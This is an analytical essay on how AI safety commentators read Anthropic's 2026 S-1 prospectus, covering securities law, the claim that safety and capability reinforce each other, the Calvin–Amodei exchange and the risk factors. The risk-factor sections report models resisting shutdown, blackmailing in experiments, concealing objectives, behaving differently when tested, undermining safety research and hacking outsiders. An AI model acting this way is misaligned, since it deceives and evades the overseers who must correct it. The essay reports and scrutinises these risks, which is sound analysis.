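# Anthropic's S-1 as read by AI safety commentators, October to November 2026

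## The filing, its dates and its readers

An S-1 is the registration statement that a company files with the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) before it first sells shares to the public. Anthropic, the artificial intelligence company behind the Claude models, filed its S-1 publicly on October 26, 2026, and its shares began trading on the Nasdaq exchange on November 19. The document's readers included AI safety commentators, meaning writers, researchers and organisations whose main concern is that advanced AI could cause catastrophic harm. They mainly wanted to know how the company describes the danger of its own product, whether it means to build AI that improves itself, and who could stop it, rather than whether to buy the shares.

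Anthropic is an American company founded in 2021, according to Michigan Public's *AI giant Anthropic prepares to sell stock to the public* (2026). Its seven co-founders had all worked at OpenAI, now its main rival. Dario Amodei is chief executive and his sister Daniela Amodei is president. Revenue was $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026, up from $1.2 billion a year earlier, according to figures from The Register quoted in Tsai's *Anthropic S-1* (2026). Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, a Delaware company whose directors must balance profit against a stated public benefit. Its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) gives that benefit as developing and maintaining advanced AI responsibly for the long-term good of humanity. A trust with no financial stake elects most of the board. The company has presented itself from the start as the careful AI developer, so safety commentators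 hold its paperwork to a standard they would not apply to most companies.

### The law behind the document

A company may not offer shares to the public in the United States until it has registered the offering or qualified for an exemption, as the SEC's *Updated Investor Bulletin* explains. The registration statement has two parts. The first is the prospectus, which tells investors about the company's business, accounts, management and risks. The second contains exhibits and other information that the company files with the SEC but need not give to buyers. The SEC's *What is a Registration Statement?* (2024) describes the prospectus as the legal offering or "selling" document, and commentators mostly mean the prospectus when they quote "the S-1".

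SEC staff review a filing and can demand changes, but the SEC does not vouch for its contents. The cover of Anthropic's S-1 carries the standard notice that no regulator has "passed upon the accuracy or adequacy of this prospectus". Much of the pressure to get the text right comes from the risk of lawsuits.

Section 11 of the Securities Act of 1933 is the main basis for those suits. It lets people who bought the shares sue if the registration statement, when it took effect, contained an untrue statement of a material fact, or left out a material fact that the law requires or that readers need to avoid being misled. (A fact is material, roughly, if a reasonable investor would care about it.) Buyers can sue the company, everyone who signed the document, every director, the underwriting banks, and accountants or other experts for the parts they certified. Buyers do not have to prove that anyone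 lied on purpose, and usually do not have to show that they relied on the passage in question. Everyone except the company can avoid liability by showing reasonable care, so the company can be liable even for an honest mistake. No buyer can recover more than the offer price, which makes the theoretical maximum about $81 billion for Anthropic's 980 million shares at $83.

Including a warning takes little effort compared with facing a liability of that size. If Anthropic's share price collapsed because someone used Claude to attack a power grid, shareholders would look for a risk that the company knew about and left out. If the prospectus had listed that risk, Anthropic could point to the warning in its defense. Courts also apply a doctrine called "bespeaks caution", under which a forecast with specific enough warnings does not count as misleading. Congress wrote a similar protection into statute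 in 1995 but excluded initial public offerings, so a company selling shares for the first time depends on the courts' doctrine. A prospectus therefore serves both to sell shares and to protect the company from lawsuits, and the same lawyers work on both purposes.

Securities law affects how much each statement in the S-1 is worth as evidence. A company can mislead investors by presenting something that has already happened as a mere possibility, and in 2021 a federal appeals court let a shareholder suit against Alphabet, Google's parent, go ahead partly on that ground. Anthropic's lawyers therefore had a reason to include real incidents alongside the hypothetical ones. The law is more lenient toward opinions. In *Omnicare* (2015), the Supreme Court held that a sincere opinion does not become an untrue statement of fact under Section 11 because it turns out wrong, although it can mislead if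 the company omits facts about its basis. Anthropic therefore takes a larger legal risk when it states how many votes a share carries than when it states what it believes about the future of AI.

Item 105 of Regulation S-K, the SEC's disclosure rules, governs the content of the warnings. According to the wording reprinted in the National Law Review, a company must discuss the material factors that make its shares a "speculative or risky" purchase and give each risk a subheading. The text at FindLaw also requires the company to explain concisely how each risk affects it or its shares, put generic risks at the end, and include a summary of no more than two pages if the discussion runs past fifteen.

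The SEC has struggled to get companies to write risk factors concisely. Its chairman, Paul Atkins, discussed the problem in a February 2026 speech. In *SEC Chair Atkins Discusses the Rise of Texas as a Delaware Rival*, he recalled that when the commission extended risk factors to annual and quarterly reports in 2005, he and his colleagues expected two or three pages on what keeps management up at night. The section is now one of the longest in an average annual report, and he called it "disclosure written by lawyers for lawyers". The fifteen-page threshold, introduced in 2020, did not help, because many companies kept the long version and added a summary at the top. Atkins left open whether risk factors exist mainly to inform investors or mainly to establish a defence in court.

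Anthropic's risk factors run to about 94 pages of a roughly 300-page filing, by the count of Nolan (2026) in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*. Much of that length is probably legal habit, but a Reuters report on the earlier draft offers a useful comparison, carried by The Straits Times as *Anthropic warns AI may pose ‘existential risks to humanity’ in IPO filing* (2026). Anthropic gave its risks about 80 of the draft's 261 main pages. SpaceX, which owns the AI developer xAI and went public earlier in the year, gave them about 38 of 277. Both companies faced the same liability under Section 11. Either Anthropic had more to warn about or it chose to warn more, and the page counts don't show which.

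DMNews' *Anthropic’s prospectus warns of “existential risks to humanity”* (2026) argues that Anthropic included the warning about humanity's survival because securities law requires it. That conclusion seems hasty. The law requires a company to disclose material risks, but the company first judges which risks are material, and Reuters could point to few if any earlier issuers that had told investors their technology might cause human extinction. The warning's inclusion shows that Anthropic and its lawyers thought including it was safer than leaving it out, but not how likely anyone at the company thinks extinction is.

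Because Item 105 requires the company to explain how each risk would affect itself or its shares, the filing describes a public disaster in terms of litigation, lost customers and uninsurable losses. Bhaskar Chakravorti, dean of global business at Tufts University's Fletcher School, complains in *Anthropic's IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI's risks to investors* (2026) that harms appear only "as they might become a cost to Anthropic", and proposes a second document, a "Public Risk Statement", for everyone else. This is a fair criticism of the rule but a weaker one of Anthropic, since any company following the rule would write this way whatever its staff believed. Anthropic could still have added more about harm to others under Item 105. Chakravorti also points to a risk factor in which Anthropic tells investors that its public statements on the dangers of AI "may be used against us in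 litigation", so broad warnings apparently carry more legal risk outside a prospectus than inside one.

### From draft to trading

Anthropic confidentially submitted a draft S-1 to the SEC on June 1, 2026, a step that Anthropic (2026) said gave it "the option to go public after the SEC completes its review". Reuters, which had seen the draft, reported on its warnings on September 29, four weeks before the public could read the text.

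The public filing followed on October 26. In its notice that day, Anthropic (2026) said it had not yet set the number of shares or the price range. The accounts in the filing ran to the end of June. An amendment on November 2 added third-quarter results, with revenue of roughly $17 billion, according to the CNBC report that Tsai quotes. Anthropic later set the price range at $70 to $78 a share, Compton (2026) reports in *Anthropic prices IPO at $83 a share, blowing past target range*.

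On November 18 the SEC declared the registration effective and the company set the price above that range, at $83. Anthropic (2026) put the offering at 980 million shares. The company sold about 956 million of them, for some $79 billion before the banks' fees, and existing holders sold the rest. The price valued the company at $1.5 trillion, according to *Anthropic prices IPO at $83 per share* (Oreskovic, 2026), so the public was buying roughly a twentieth of it. The 94 pages of risk factors did not deter buyers. Trading opened the next day at $111.50 and closed at $97.17, according to DMNews.

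Section 11 applies to the text as it stood when the registration took effect on November 18, but the early commentary is based on the text filed on October 26, before the amendment. The main close reading appeared on October 28, while most of the argument among safety commentators ran through November.

### The readers

That close reading is by Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes the newsletter *Don't Worry About the Vase*. He covers AI at length every week and thinks there is a serious chance that it kills everyone. He specialises in going through long documents that other people skim, especially the "model cards" in which AI companies describe how they tested a new system. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) promises the filing "the full RTFB of model card treatment". RTFB is a rude abbreviation for reading the whole bill before commenting on it.

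The Center for AI Safety is a non-profit organisation best known for its one-sentence statement of 2023 that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. Dario Amodei signed it. The center was also behind the public statement of November 18, 2026 that calls his company, Anthropic, "not a safe AI company".

LessWrong is a web forum where many people who work on AI alignment (getting AI systems to pursue the aims their developers intend) publish their work and criticise one another's. The forum has no collective position on Anthropic, and some of its contributors work for the company, so a post's credibility depends only on its author's argument.

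Some of the filing's readers used to work at AI companies. Steven Adler was a safety researcher at OpenAI and now writes about the industry. Jacob Coxon worked at Anthropic. The Reuters report mentions him in passing as a former colleague of Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at the company, who shared Hubinger's view that AI has a greater than 10% chance of killing humanity within a decade. Coxon can compare the S-1 with what he saw inside Anthropic, while Adler has to read it as an outsider, though he can describe how a competing laboratory worked.

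These readers share a premise that affects what they notice. They tend to suspect evasion in soft language about extinction, where a securities lawyer might see ordinary drafting. In *Post-Noise Notes on the Anthropic S-1*, published the same day as Mowshowitz's notes, the investor and writer Paul Kedrosky (2026) wrote that the filing had become a "Rorschach test" onto which optimists and pessimists projected what they already felt. His five headings deal with the company's cash, its growth, how long the growth can last, and how little control shareholders get, and none is about catastrophe. Control is the only large subject he plainly shares with the safety commentators.

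Mowshowitz's post opens with ten takeaways "for those already familiar with Anthropic", followed by a table of contents with 35 entries. The first entries cover money, the classes of shares, and who governs and owns the company. He then comments on each passage he thinks relevant. Some headings come in numbered pairs, such as "People Are Worried About AI Killing Everyone" and "Supply Chain Risk", because the prospectus returns to the same subjects; he remarks that much of it "gets repeated many times". He also says that he skips a lot of material as technical or pro forma, so a subject missing from his post may still appear in the prospectus.

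Mowshowitz is hostile to some parts of the filing but fair about others. When critics accused Anthropic of hiding weak third-quarter results by leaving them out of the October filing, he disagreed. He thought twenty-six days was too short to prepare full accounts to the standard required for an S-1. He expected the figures in the next amendment, and they arrived five days later.

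## The claim that safety and capability support each other

Anthropic tells investors, in effect, that it can make AI safer by building more powerful AI and selling it. The Business Times' *Safer AI through more powerful models?* (2026) calls this the offering's central paradox. The closest quoted wording is from the September draft, in which, according to The Straits Times, Anthropic wrote that everyone shares the duty to make AI dependable and secure, and that "the market will reward it". This covers only part of the idea, because Anthropic stated only a belief that safety will attract customers. It did not say there that safety research makes a model more capable, or that a more capable model is easier to make safe.

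Anthropic's website for the offering groups safety and capability together without arguing that they support each other. One of the eleven chapters in the roadshow video, the company's presentation to potential investors, is called "Frontier and safety research".

The co-founders were more guarded in the letter to investors that accompanies the prospectus. *Anthropic is not pitching Normal Technology* (Turner, 2026) quotes their remark that AI has "unusually large externalities", or effects on people who neither buy nor sell it. They wrote that encouraging the good effects and defending against the bad partly conflicts with "the natural incentives of a for-profit company".

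The claims that the market will reward safety and that safety is in tension with profit can both be true if "safety" covers two different things. A bank that buys Claude wants a model that keeps its data private and doesn't invent figures, and it will pay for that. It gains almost nothing from a filter that stops a stranger from using Claude to design a pathogen, but safety commentators worry mostly about that kind of misuse.

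The idea that safety and capability support each other also conflates three claims that need different evidence: that safety research makes a better product, that commercial success pays for safety work and gives the company influence, and that a careful company at the frontier raises its rivals' standards.

### Safety as a selling point

Some safety research also improves the product, because the same work makes a model both less dangerous and more useful. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate a model's answers and the ratings steer its training, began partly as safety research by Dario Amodei and others at OpenAI. It later helped turn raw text predictors into usable chatbots. Research on stopping outsiders from hijacking AI agents is also valuable to any company that lets an agent read its email.

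The main evidence that customers pay for safety is how many customers Anthropic has. The company reports that more than 11,900 customers each brought in at least $100,000 over twelve months, over twelve times as many as a year earlier. The roadshow video has chapters on the drug maker Bristol Myers Squibb and the insurer AIG. Companies in such heavily regulated industries plausibly prefer a supplier with a reputation for care.

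But *Understanding Anthropic* (Hobart, 2026) gives a simpler explanation for the growth. It credits an early bet on scaling laws (the finding that models improve predictably with more data and computing power) and a good choice of first customers, who were software engineers at start-ups and at the firms keenest on AI. The company's programming tool, Claude Code, took off at the end of 2025. A business user at the 95th percentile of Claude Code spending pays about twenty times as much a month as one without the tool.

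The timing favours Hobart's account. Revenue grew by 48% in the last quarter of 2025, then by 132% and 144% in the next two. By then Anthropic had presented itself as the careful AI company for over four years, so its reputation can't explain why sales took off when they did, though it may have helped win customers once the tool existed. When growth slowed to 45% in the third quarter of 2026, Mowshowitz pointed to unpopular Opus models, an impressive rival from OpenAI, and problems over data retention with Anthropic's Fable model. He did not list doubts about catastrophic risk among the causes.

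The claim is weakest where a safeguard protects someone other than the customer. A filter on dangerous biology will sometimes refuse a legitimate biologist, who can then try a competitor. An extra month of testing delays sales of the new model by a month. Anthropic still has a commercial reason to prevent disasters. *Anthropic Wants To Set The Rules* (Lansing, 2026) quotes the company's statement in the filing that any safety incident "could prove significantly damaging to our business". That reason is strongest for incidents that the public hears about and can trace to the company. Anthropic also warns that openness could put it at a disadvantage, because regulators could use its disclosures to demand more of it than of "less transparent competitors".

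Anthropic also said in the draft that the returns on its safety investments are unclear. According to The Straits Times, it called safety efforts "resource-intensive" and said it had to divide limited funds among computing power, expensive AI talent and safety. It did not disclose how much it spends on safety research. This admission is weaker evidence against the claim than it seems, because the returns on most research are uncertain and lawyers have good reason to say so. But it does count against stronger versions of the claim. If safety work reliably produced better models, Anthropic would have less reason to describe it as competing for money with computing power and talent.

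Anthropic said in September that about 6% of the computing power it used for AI research in a sample week in July went to safety work, the only such figure it has given. One week is a small sample, and some safety research needs people more than chips. Anyone who thinks safety and capability research are largely the same work also has to explain how Anthropic separated them well enough to calculate the figure.

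The filing offers little support for the reverse claim, that greater capability brings greater safety. In the draft, Anthropic warned that developing "highly advanced models" and extending their uses could further increase the risk of the models causing harm. More capable models may still help researchers find flaws in other models, but this improves safety overall only if the help outweighs the added danger.

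### Paying for research and buying influence

Commercial success could help safety even if customers cared nothing about it, because politicians listen to large companies and revenue pays researchers. For this to work, Anthropic has to fund safety research that would otherwise not happen, and use its influence to get rules that it will sometimes find inconvenient. The safety benefits also have to outweigh the danger it adds by building stronger models to earn the money.

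In a passage of the S-1 that Lansing quotes, Anthropic tells investors that it has argued for rules that could limit its products "or otherwise slow our growth relative to competitors". Amodei similarly concedes in his essay *Policy on the AI Exponential* that every new technology presents "a dilemma between innovation and safety" and that regulation can reduce a product's benefits as well as its harms. Both statements conflict with the idea that safety and growth always go together.

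Lansing doubts that Anthropic's influence serves safety. Anthropic opposed SB 1047, a California AI safety bill that the governor vetoed in 2024, and then endorsed the far weaker SB 53. In October *Politico* reported that the company had been quietly promoting its own federal bill, which would let the government block a model that posed an imminent risk of killing more than 50 people. Lansing concludes that Anthropic wants to keep control of regulation. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, finds the draft bill stronger in some ways than the Frontier Act it was based on, and weaker in others. He does not find it clearly better than passing nothing, because it would have overridden so much state law. Anthropic evidently has access to lawmakers, but it is much less clear that it uses that access to get stricter rules than the country would otherwise have.

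Zarkesh (2026), a former employee who led a research infrastructure team, raises a more basic problem in *A Letter to My Former Colleagues*. Zarkesh accepts that Anthropic's founding premise was sincere and that Amodei cares deeply about the world, but worries that the premise makes compromises on safety easier to justify. People who think Anthropic will do more good than its competitors have an altruistic reason to keep it ahead. Zarkesh describes a company that at first wasn't sure it should do capabilities research at all, later planned to stay near the frontier without accelerating it, and over time came to see pushing forward as desirable.

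This is one person's account, but its reasoning doesn't depend on anyone's memory. If influence justifies staying at the frontier, more influence justifies getting further ahead, and the argument has no stopping point. Anthropic also faces commercial pressure to keep advancing. In its draft filing, it told investors that new models drive its revenue, and that it can't stay at the frontier without releasing them in a "continuous and overlapping cadence". In September it released a new Opus model ten days after Amodei published an essay calling for AI developers to pace their progress.

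### The race to the top

Amodei calls his strategy the "race to the top". In an October reply that Mowshowitz reprints, he wrote that Anthropic can "raise the bar for the entire industry" by showing that a company can build AI responsibly. He added that he had "learned repeatedly" that this works much better when the company setting the example is at the frontier.

The claim holds only if rivals adopt a practice because Anthropic did, and keep it once it becomes expensive. The improvement must also be worth more than the time lost when another strong competitor makes everyone hurry.

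Amodei has offered some evidence for the first step. At the Council on Foreign Relations in 2025, he said that the other companies "all followed suit" within months of Anthropic publishing its Responsible Scaling Policy, a set of commitments to strengthen safeguards as models grow more capable. The dates roughly match his account. Anthropic published its policy in September 2023, OpenAI published a comparable framework that December, and Google DeepMind published one the following May. But the British government had also asked AI companies for such policies before its safety summit in November 2023, so Anthropic's example was not the only pressure on them. Amodei also said that Anthropic sometimes follows the others.

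A safety policy is also easy to copy until it requires a company to stop doing something profitable. Amodei told the same audience that Anthropic's commitments had held up "pretty well" so far, "fingers crossed". The company has since dropped its unilateral commitments to slow down or stop. If rivals do follow Anthropic's lead, they may also loosen their rules when it does.

Export controls are a less encouraging case. Anthropic still supports them, but Mowshowitz notes that OpenAI has stopped. Anthropic's request for industry-wide standards also suggests that its example is not enough, since a company confident in its example would have less need to ask for laws. Amodei could fairly answer that examples and laws work together, because a company first shows that a practice is workable and legislators then require it of everyone. That is roughly what happened when SB 53 required large developers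 to publish safety frameworks.

All this assumes that powerful AI is coming with or without Anthropic. In the document that sets out the values it wants Claude to have, which Lansing quotes, the company calls its position a "calculated bet" that, if powerful AI is coming regardless, it is better to have developers focused on safety at the frontier. In *Anthropic is not living up to its ideals* (2026), Nate Soares, who heads the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and writes on LessWrong as So8res, does not claim to know whether that bet is moral. He argues that anyone who sets out to build superintelligence because others would do it worse also takes on a duty to do everything possible to change the circumstances. On this view, Anthropic can't treat the race as fixed, because its own conduct partly determines the race's speed.

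### "Big Mission" and a normal company

Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic wants to "claim Big Mission" in the filing while sounding as normal as possible. In his view, the filing plays down both the danger of AI and the company's "willingness to pay real costs for safety", and he suspects that Anthropic would give up more for safety than it tells shareholders. Critics more often accuse Anthropic of exaggerating its commitment to safety. The Center for AI Safety's *Anthropic is Not a Safe AI Company* (2026), for example, puts the "safety" in the company's branding in quotation marks.

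A company might play down its willingness to withhold its best product because fund managers deciding what to pay for a share don't want to hear about it. But liability for omissions gave Anthropic's lawyers a reason to disclose it, since shelving a model could cost shareholders money. Anthropic does give a general warning on the cover of the S-1, where it mentions its duty to balance profit against public benefit. Mowshowitz's own post includes the heading "Anthropic Does Not Fully Maximize Profits". So the willingness is disclosed, at least in outline, and his complaint is about emphasis. But shareholders still can't tell from this duty how much revenue the company would give up, or for what.

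Turner had nearly the opposite impression. Turner read the founders' letter along with the filing and noted that Anthropic tells investors its technology might cure cancer and Alzheimer's disease, help someone design biological weapons, disrupt the economy more than earlier technologies did, and make authoritarian governments harder to dislodge. "I don't think this is the S-1 of a normal technology," Turner wrote. Turner's examples mostly concern the scale of what AI might do, whereas Mowshowitz objects that the filing treats alignment mostly as a prosaic problem and touches on existential risk only briefly.

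Mowshowitz seems right that Anthropic wants both an enormous mission and an ordinary growing business. That needn't be evasive, since someone who sincerely believes that safety sells can describe both without feeling any contradiction. But this belief also makes it easy to avoid saying what happens when the two conflict.

### Calvin's list and Amodei's reply

The argument over what Anthropic gives up for safety became public shortly before the filing did. Nathan Calvin, a lawyer known for his work at the AI policy group Encode, criticised the company's response to the leak of its draft federal bill and asked, in Mowshowitz's paraphrase, what Anthropic even is. He listed nine things from the past year that he thought fit poorly with its stated concerns. Amodei replied at length under his own name, praising Calvin's work, agreeing that some of the examples were mistakes, and defending the overall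 record. The table groups Calvin's items by the answer each received, following Mowshowitz's summary.

| Calvin's criticisms | Amodei's answer |
|---|---|
| A team designing the company's own chips; deals for $500 billion of computing power; Claude "leading" 26% of AI development tasks; heavy internal use of computing power to speed up AI research | Ordinary business that began before he called for pacing |
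| A new Responsible Scaling Policy without unilateral commitments to slow or stop; a weaker compliance framework with no binding rules on internal use of models | The company needs the flexibility |
| A letter to Congress, later walked back, blaming misconfiguration for incidents in which Claude hacked outsiders; the comment "you can't do safety from second place"; the draft federal bill | Anthropic could have handled these better, and he takes responsibility |

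Amodei then listed choices that he said had cost Anthropic commercially and made AI safer. He wrote that Anthropic supported SB 53 when AI regulation was unpopular and supporting it was politically dangerous, and that it had argued for a stronger version than the one that passed. It put very strong biological safeguards on its models after worrying results in trials of how much the models could help someone make a weapon, and it had blocked possible attempts at such misuse. It delayed the release of Mythos, its most powerful model at the time. The list also includes his policy essay, a dispute with the US Department of War, support for export controls, a refusal to sell to companies based in China, long safety reports, and a 5% stock contribution to a public benefit fund.

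Amodei told Calvin that these measures were "very costly to us commercially". That defence fits awkwardly with his company's pitch to investors at the time that the market would reward safety. Both can be true if each measure loses money at first and earns it back through trust. But then the measures, including the biological safeguards, are investments, which makes them weaker evidence of what Anthropic would sacrifice for safety.

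A costly choice is good evidence of a company's values only if a company with different values would not have made it. Amodei acknowledged that a critic could suggest an ulterior motive for every item. Mowshowitz rejects the idea that any of them was a "nefarious scheme" and agrees that they came at substantial cost. He also thinks that other legitimate considerations compelled Anthropic to act as it did in several cases, including in ways not obvious to the public. Strict biological safeguards, for instance, also protect Anthropic from being the company whose model helped kill people. Outsiders can't easily tell how much concern for safety contributed to each decision.

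Better evidence for Amodei's sincerity comes from outside the list. Alexander (2026), in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, points out that the heads of AI companies gave the same warnings before they had companies, and in many cases before they worked in the industry. Experts without company ties are worried too. In a 2024 survey of 1,580 AI researchers, mostly academics, more than half put the chance of human extinction or similarly permanent disempowerment at 10% or higher. Warnings made before the companies existed are hard to explain as a plan to raise the share price. But the warnings are little evidence that the strategy works, since a sincere person can be wrong about the effects of joining a race.

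Amodei wrote that his list would "far outweigh" Calvin's, but the items on the two lists can't be measured in a common unit. At the offer price, 5% of Anthropic would be worth about $75 billion, but that money would not by itself make a model safer. Calvin could add up the computing deals and still not know how much danger they create. Each writer also chose his own examples, so the length of either list means little.

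Amodei's list is evidence against the view that Anthropic simply maximises profit, unless a cynic can convincingly explain nearly every item as self-interest. Calvin's list is good evidence that the company has also been working hard to go faster. Both can be right, and Mowshowitz makes a similar point when he writes that a company can be the best of the alternatives and still "insufficient to meet the moment". Amodei's list doesn't include a decision to hold back the development of a more capable model. The delay to Mythos comes closest, but it limited who could use a model that Anthropic had already built.

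## The warnings about catastrophe and the incidents disclosed

The risk factors begin on page 26 of Anthropic's S-1. *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI* (Ortutay, 2026) describes risks ranging from losing key staff to losing control of AI. Safety commentators were mostly interested in the passages on catastrophe and misbehaving models.

### The wording of the warnings

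ABC News' *Anthropic's SEC filing devotes 90 pages to risk* (2026) quotes the filing's main sentence on extinction in full. In it, Anthropic writes that people inside the company, other researchers, regulators, policymakers and people in the industry have raised concerns that sufficiently advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" unless developers build and run it with appropriate safeguards, oversight and security. An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of a permanent loss of humanity's prospects. The sentence singles out systems that people misuse, weaponize or leave to act with a high degree of autonomy.

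That sentence is 61 words long, less than a thousandth of the section, which *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks* (Mills, 2026) puts at 69,800 words. Mowshowitz's paired headings suggest that Anthropic returns to the subject at least once, but even ten sentences of that length would make up less than 1% of the section.

Anthropic warns that as AI systems gain autonomy, they could "take harmful actions independently and at scale without human intervention". The cause might be misalignment, a mistake in specifying the system's objective, or the system's attempts to preserve itself. The Straits Times reported that Anthropic gave examples of self-preservation in the September draft, such as attempts to "resist shutdown" or to "conceal or manipulate information", and behaviour "resembling blackmail".

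The best-known blackmail cases come from experiments. A post on Anthropic's Alignment Science Blog describes earlier tests in which leading models behaved harmfully. The scenarios included blackmail, corporate spying and murder. Anthropic says it has since made such behaviour much less common in the original blackmail tests. The tests are not evidence that Claude has blackmailed a real customer, but they do suggest how a model might act in a similar situation in real use.

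Anthropic also tells investors that it can't fully rely on its own safety tests. In the draft it wrote that a model's possible awareness of being tested "creates a significant limitation on our ability to assess model safety". A model that can tell a test from real use might behave well only during the test, in which case a good result would be little evidence of how it behaves with customers. Anthropic added that models sometimes develop unexpected capabilities in training, and that it may not discover them until after release, when they have already caused a serious incident.

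According to Nolan, Anthropic also wrote in the public filing that its models have become better at getting around some safety techniques, including by hiding their objectives, and that its ability to measure how aligned they are "may decline as a result". Mills mentions another warning, that AI could work too fast for human reviewers to keep up.

Nolan quotes a passage describing a circular problem. Claude models write much of Anthropic's code and "increasingly perform our research, including our safety research". A misaligned model working inside the company could therefore undermine the research meant to detect misalignment, or introduce weaknesses into the training of later models. This could also result in models "operating outside of our intended controls".

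Anthropic is more direct about weapons. It writes that its most capable models "have demonstrated" capabilities that could give "meaningful assistance" to people trying to develop chemical, biological or other dangerous weapons. It expects the same of future models and concedes that its safeguards are incomplete. It also warns that the damage from an AI catastrophe would exceed what any single insurer, and possibly the whole insurance industry, could cover.

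### Mowshowitz's criticism

Readers can use these passages to test Mowshowitz's complaint that existential risk comes up "briefly only in the passive voice" and that Anthropic treats alignment issues mostly as "prosaic".

He is right about the passive voice. "Concerns have been raised" lets Anthropic report a belief without stating whether the company shares it. The sentence does identify some of the worried people, including people at Anthropic, but only by category.

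Anthropic states its other opinions more openly. In a passage about the global economy that ABC News quotes, it writes, "We believe this abundance of AI will rapidly transform every sector", and in the draft it used "we believe" for the idea that the market will reward trustworthy AI. Securities law doesn't explain this difference very well, because its leniency toward sincere opinions would also cover "we believe advanced AI could kill everyone". Commercial caution is a better explanation, along with Anthropic's worry that opponents will use its warnings against it in other lawsuits.

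The reticence seems limited to extinction. Anthropic writes in the active voice that its most capable models have demonstrated dangerous capabilities, and names its own product as the source of the danger.

The complaint that Anthropic treats alignment as an ordinary product problem, a defect that the manufacturer can find by testing and then fix, is only half right. Anthropic does describe the consequences of poor alignment as any maker of medical devices might describe the risks of its products. In a passage that Ortutay quotes, it warns that if its models improve faster than its safety measures, the result could be "safety incidents, regulatory intervention, or reputational harm".

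But the problems themselves are unusual for a product. Anthropic tells investors that its models may behave better when they are being tested, and that they may help design the tests. Mowshowitz evidently noticed these passages, since one of his headings is "Claude Seems Pretty Misaligned to Anthropic". His criticism is strongest as a point about proportion, because a reader could finish the section knowing that Anthropic may lose the ability to measure alignment and still think that the worst result would be a fine and some bad publicity.

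### Hubinger's estimate

Nearly seven weeks before the public filing, Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, described the same risk in much plainer words. He was responding to his colleague Jacob Coxon's resignation. According to State of AI's *Anthropic Spent Five Years Warning That AI Could Kill Us* (2026), Hubinger wrote that "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans" and put the chance above 10% within the decade. He added that the company does "not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence", meaning AI far more capable than any human.

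Hubinger also said that the risk from current models is low. Most headlines omitted this caveat, but *Anthropic Researcher Says There’s 10% Chance of AI Killing ‘All Humans’* (Maxwell, 2026) reported it. Hubinger was worried about future systems capable of recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds more capable AI with less and less human work.

Hubinger used "we" and "believe" where the filing has "concerns have been raised". He also gave a probability and a timeframe, which the risk factor does not. Amodei has also been specific in public. Nolan reports that Amodei has put the chance of AI destroying humanity at 10% to 25%. In September, according to Ortutay, Amodei warned that within six to twelve months AI could be capable of leading a swarm of agents that takes over the entire internet. An investor would be unlikely to infer from the phrase "within our organization" that the people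 who have raised concerns include the chief executive and the head of alignment science.

The lack of a plan is a more important omission from the warning than the missing number. The risk factor describes a danger that arises if developers fail to use "appropriate safeguards", which implies that such safeguards exist or will exist in time. Hubinger said that Anthropic doesn't yet have a plan for aligning the systems that worry him. The company comes closest to saying this in a passage that Mills quotes, which warns that capabilities may "advance more rapidly than our ability to develop, validate, and implement" safety measures. This still suggests that the measures are coming and might be late. An investor could accept the whole warning without learning that the company has no plan for superintelligence.

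State of AI predicted in September that Hubinger's statement would make the risk factors hard to write. If Anthropic described the danger as its staff did, it would give hostile lawyers and senators a signed document conceding that its main product may be catastrophically dangerous. If it played the danger down, its head of alignment science would be on record contradicting it. State of AI expected the company to describe the danger as a matter of regulation, reputation and liability.

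That prediction was mostly right, although Anthropic also named existential risk outright. Anthropic may have included the words "within our organization" partly because of the second problem, since they would make it hard for shareholders to claim that the company had hidden its employees' fears.

Some critics think Hubinger shouldn't have given a number. Gold (2026) argues in *Please stop quantifying your AI existential risk vibes* that stating a probability implies expertise, so the public assumes that "10%" from an alignment lead is an expert estimate. But nobody has ever observed an extinction caused by AI, and no field has a record of predicting one. This is a good reason to treat the figure as a considered guess, and a respectable reason to keep it out of a prospectus. It doesn't justify omitting that the company has no plan, because that is a fact about the company that Hubinger is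 well placed to know.

Anthropic's lawyers may not be the only source of the soft language. Nate Soares, writing as So8res, describes a September interview in which Anderson Cooper asked Amodei whether he earnestly believed that AI could kill all humans. By Soares's account, Amodei changed the subject and came closest to answering when he said that the "chance that things go wrong" is "not all that high". That is an odd way to describe a 10% to 25% chance. Companies preparing to sell shares restrain what their executives say in public, so the offering may have influenced this answer too.

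### An extraordinary warning or boilerplate

Most reporters thought the warnings were remarkable. Mills calls them the wildest risk factors in the history of public offerings and writes that no other company in modern times has gone to such extremes. CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* quotes an expert as saying that "this is not an ordinary technology risk". It also cites Jay Ritter, a University of Florida professor who studies public offerings, as saying that companies going public commonly disclose a wide range of risks.

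As in the comparison with SpaceX, the length of the risk factors is a poor guide to how dangerous a company is. In the chart with Mills's article, the quantum computing company Quantinuum comes second with 50,400 words of risk factors, more than three times Meta's 15,600.

The wording is more informative because Anthropic's lawyers had little boilerplate to copy from earlier filings. In September, Semafor's *How do you price the end of the world?* (2026) discussed how the law firms working for Anthropic and OpenAI would phrase the possible end of civilisation, and included its own attempt. Anthropic's paragraph may become boilerplate if OpenAI and others copy it.

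The mention of extinction also has very little use as a legal defence, because no shareholder would be left to sue if AI killed everyone. State of AI points out that securities law assumes the worst outcome is financial, so an extinction warning is either the most material risk factor ever filed or a category error. The word "catastrophic" is much more useful to the company, because a disaster that killed thousands of people would leave many potential plaintiffs. "Existential" mainly protects Anthropic from the charge that it told the public one thing and investors another. This makes it a little more likely that the company used the word because people there take the risk seriously.

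The sceptics' stronger point is that the extinction warning commits Anthropic to nothing. The company names no level of danger at which it would stop, and it could train a larger model the day after publishing the warning without breaking its word. The passage is still useful as a record of what the company knew, and regulators or courts can quote it later. Mowshowitz holds a similar view of the whole document. He calls S-1s mostly repetitious boilerplate but adds that "the parts that count still count".

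### What "could" happen and what did

A warning that something could happen is almost impossible to prove false. Anthropic's warning will still have been true even if AI never seriously harms anyone. Other people can check a statement that something did happen, because it concerns a particular model, a date and usually a victim. If such a statement is false, it is the clearest ground for a suit under Section 11. The Alphabet case showed that it is also legally risky to say only that something "could" happen when it already has.

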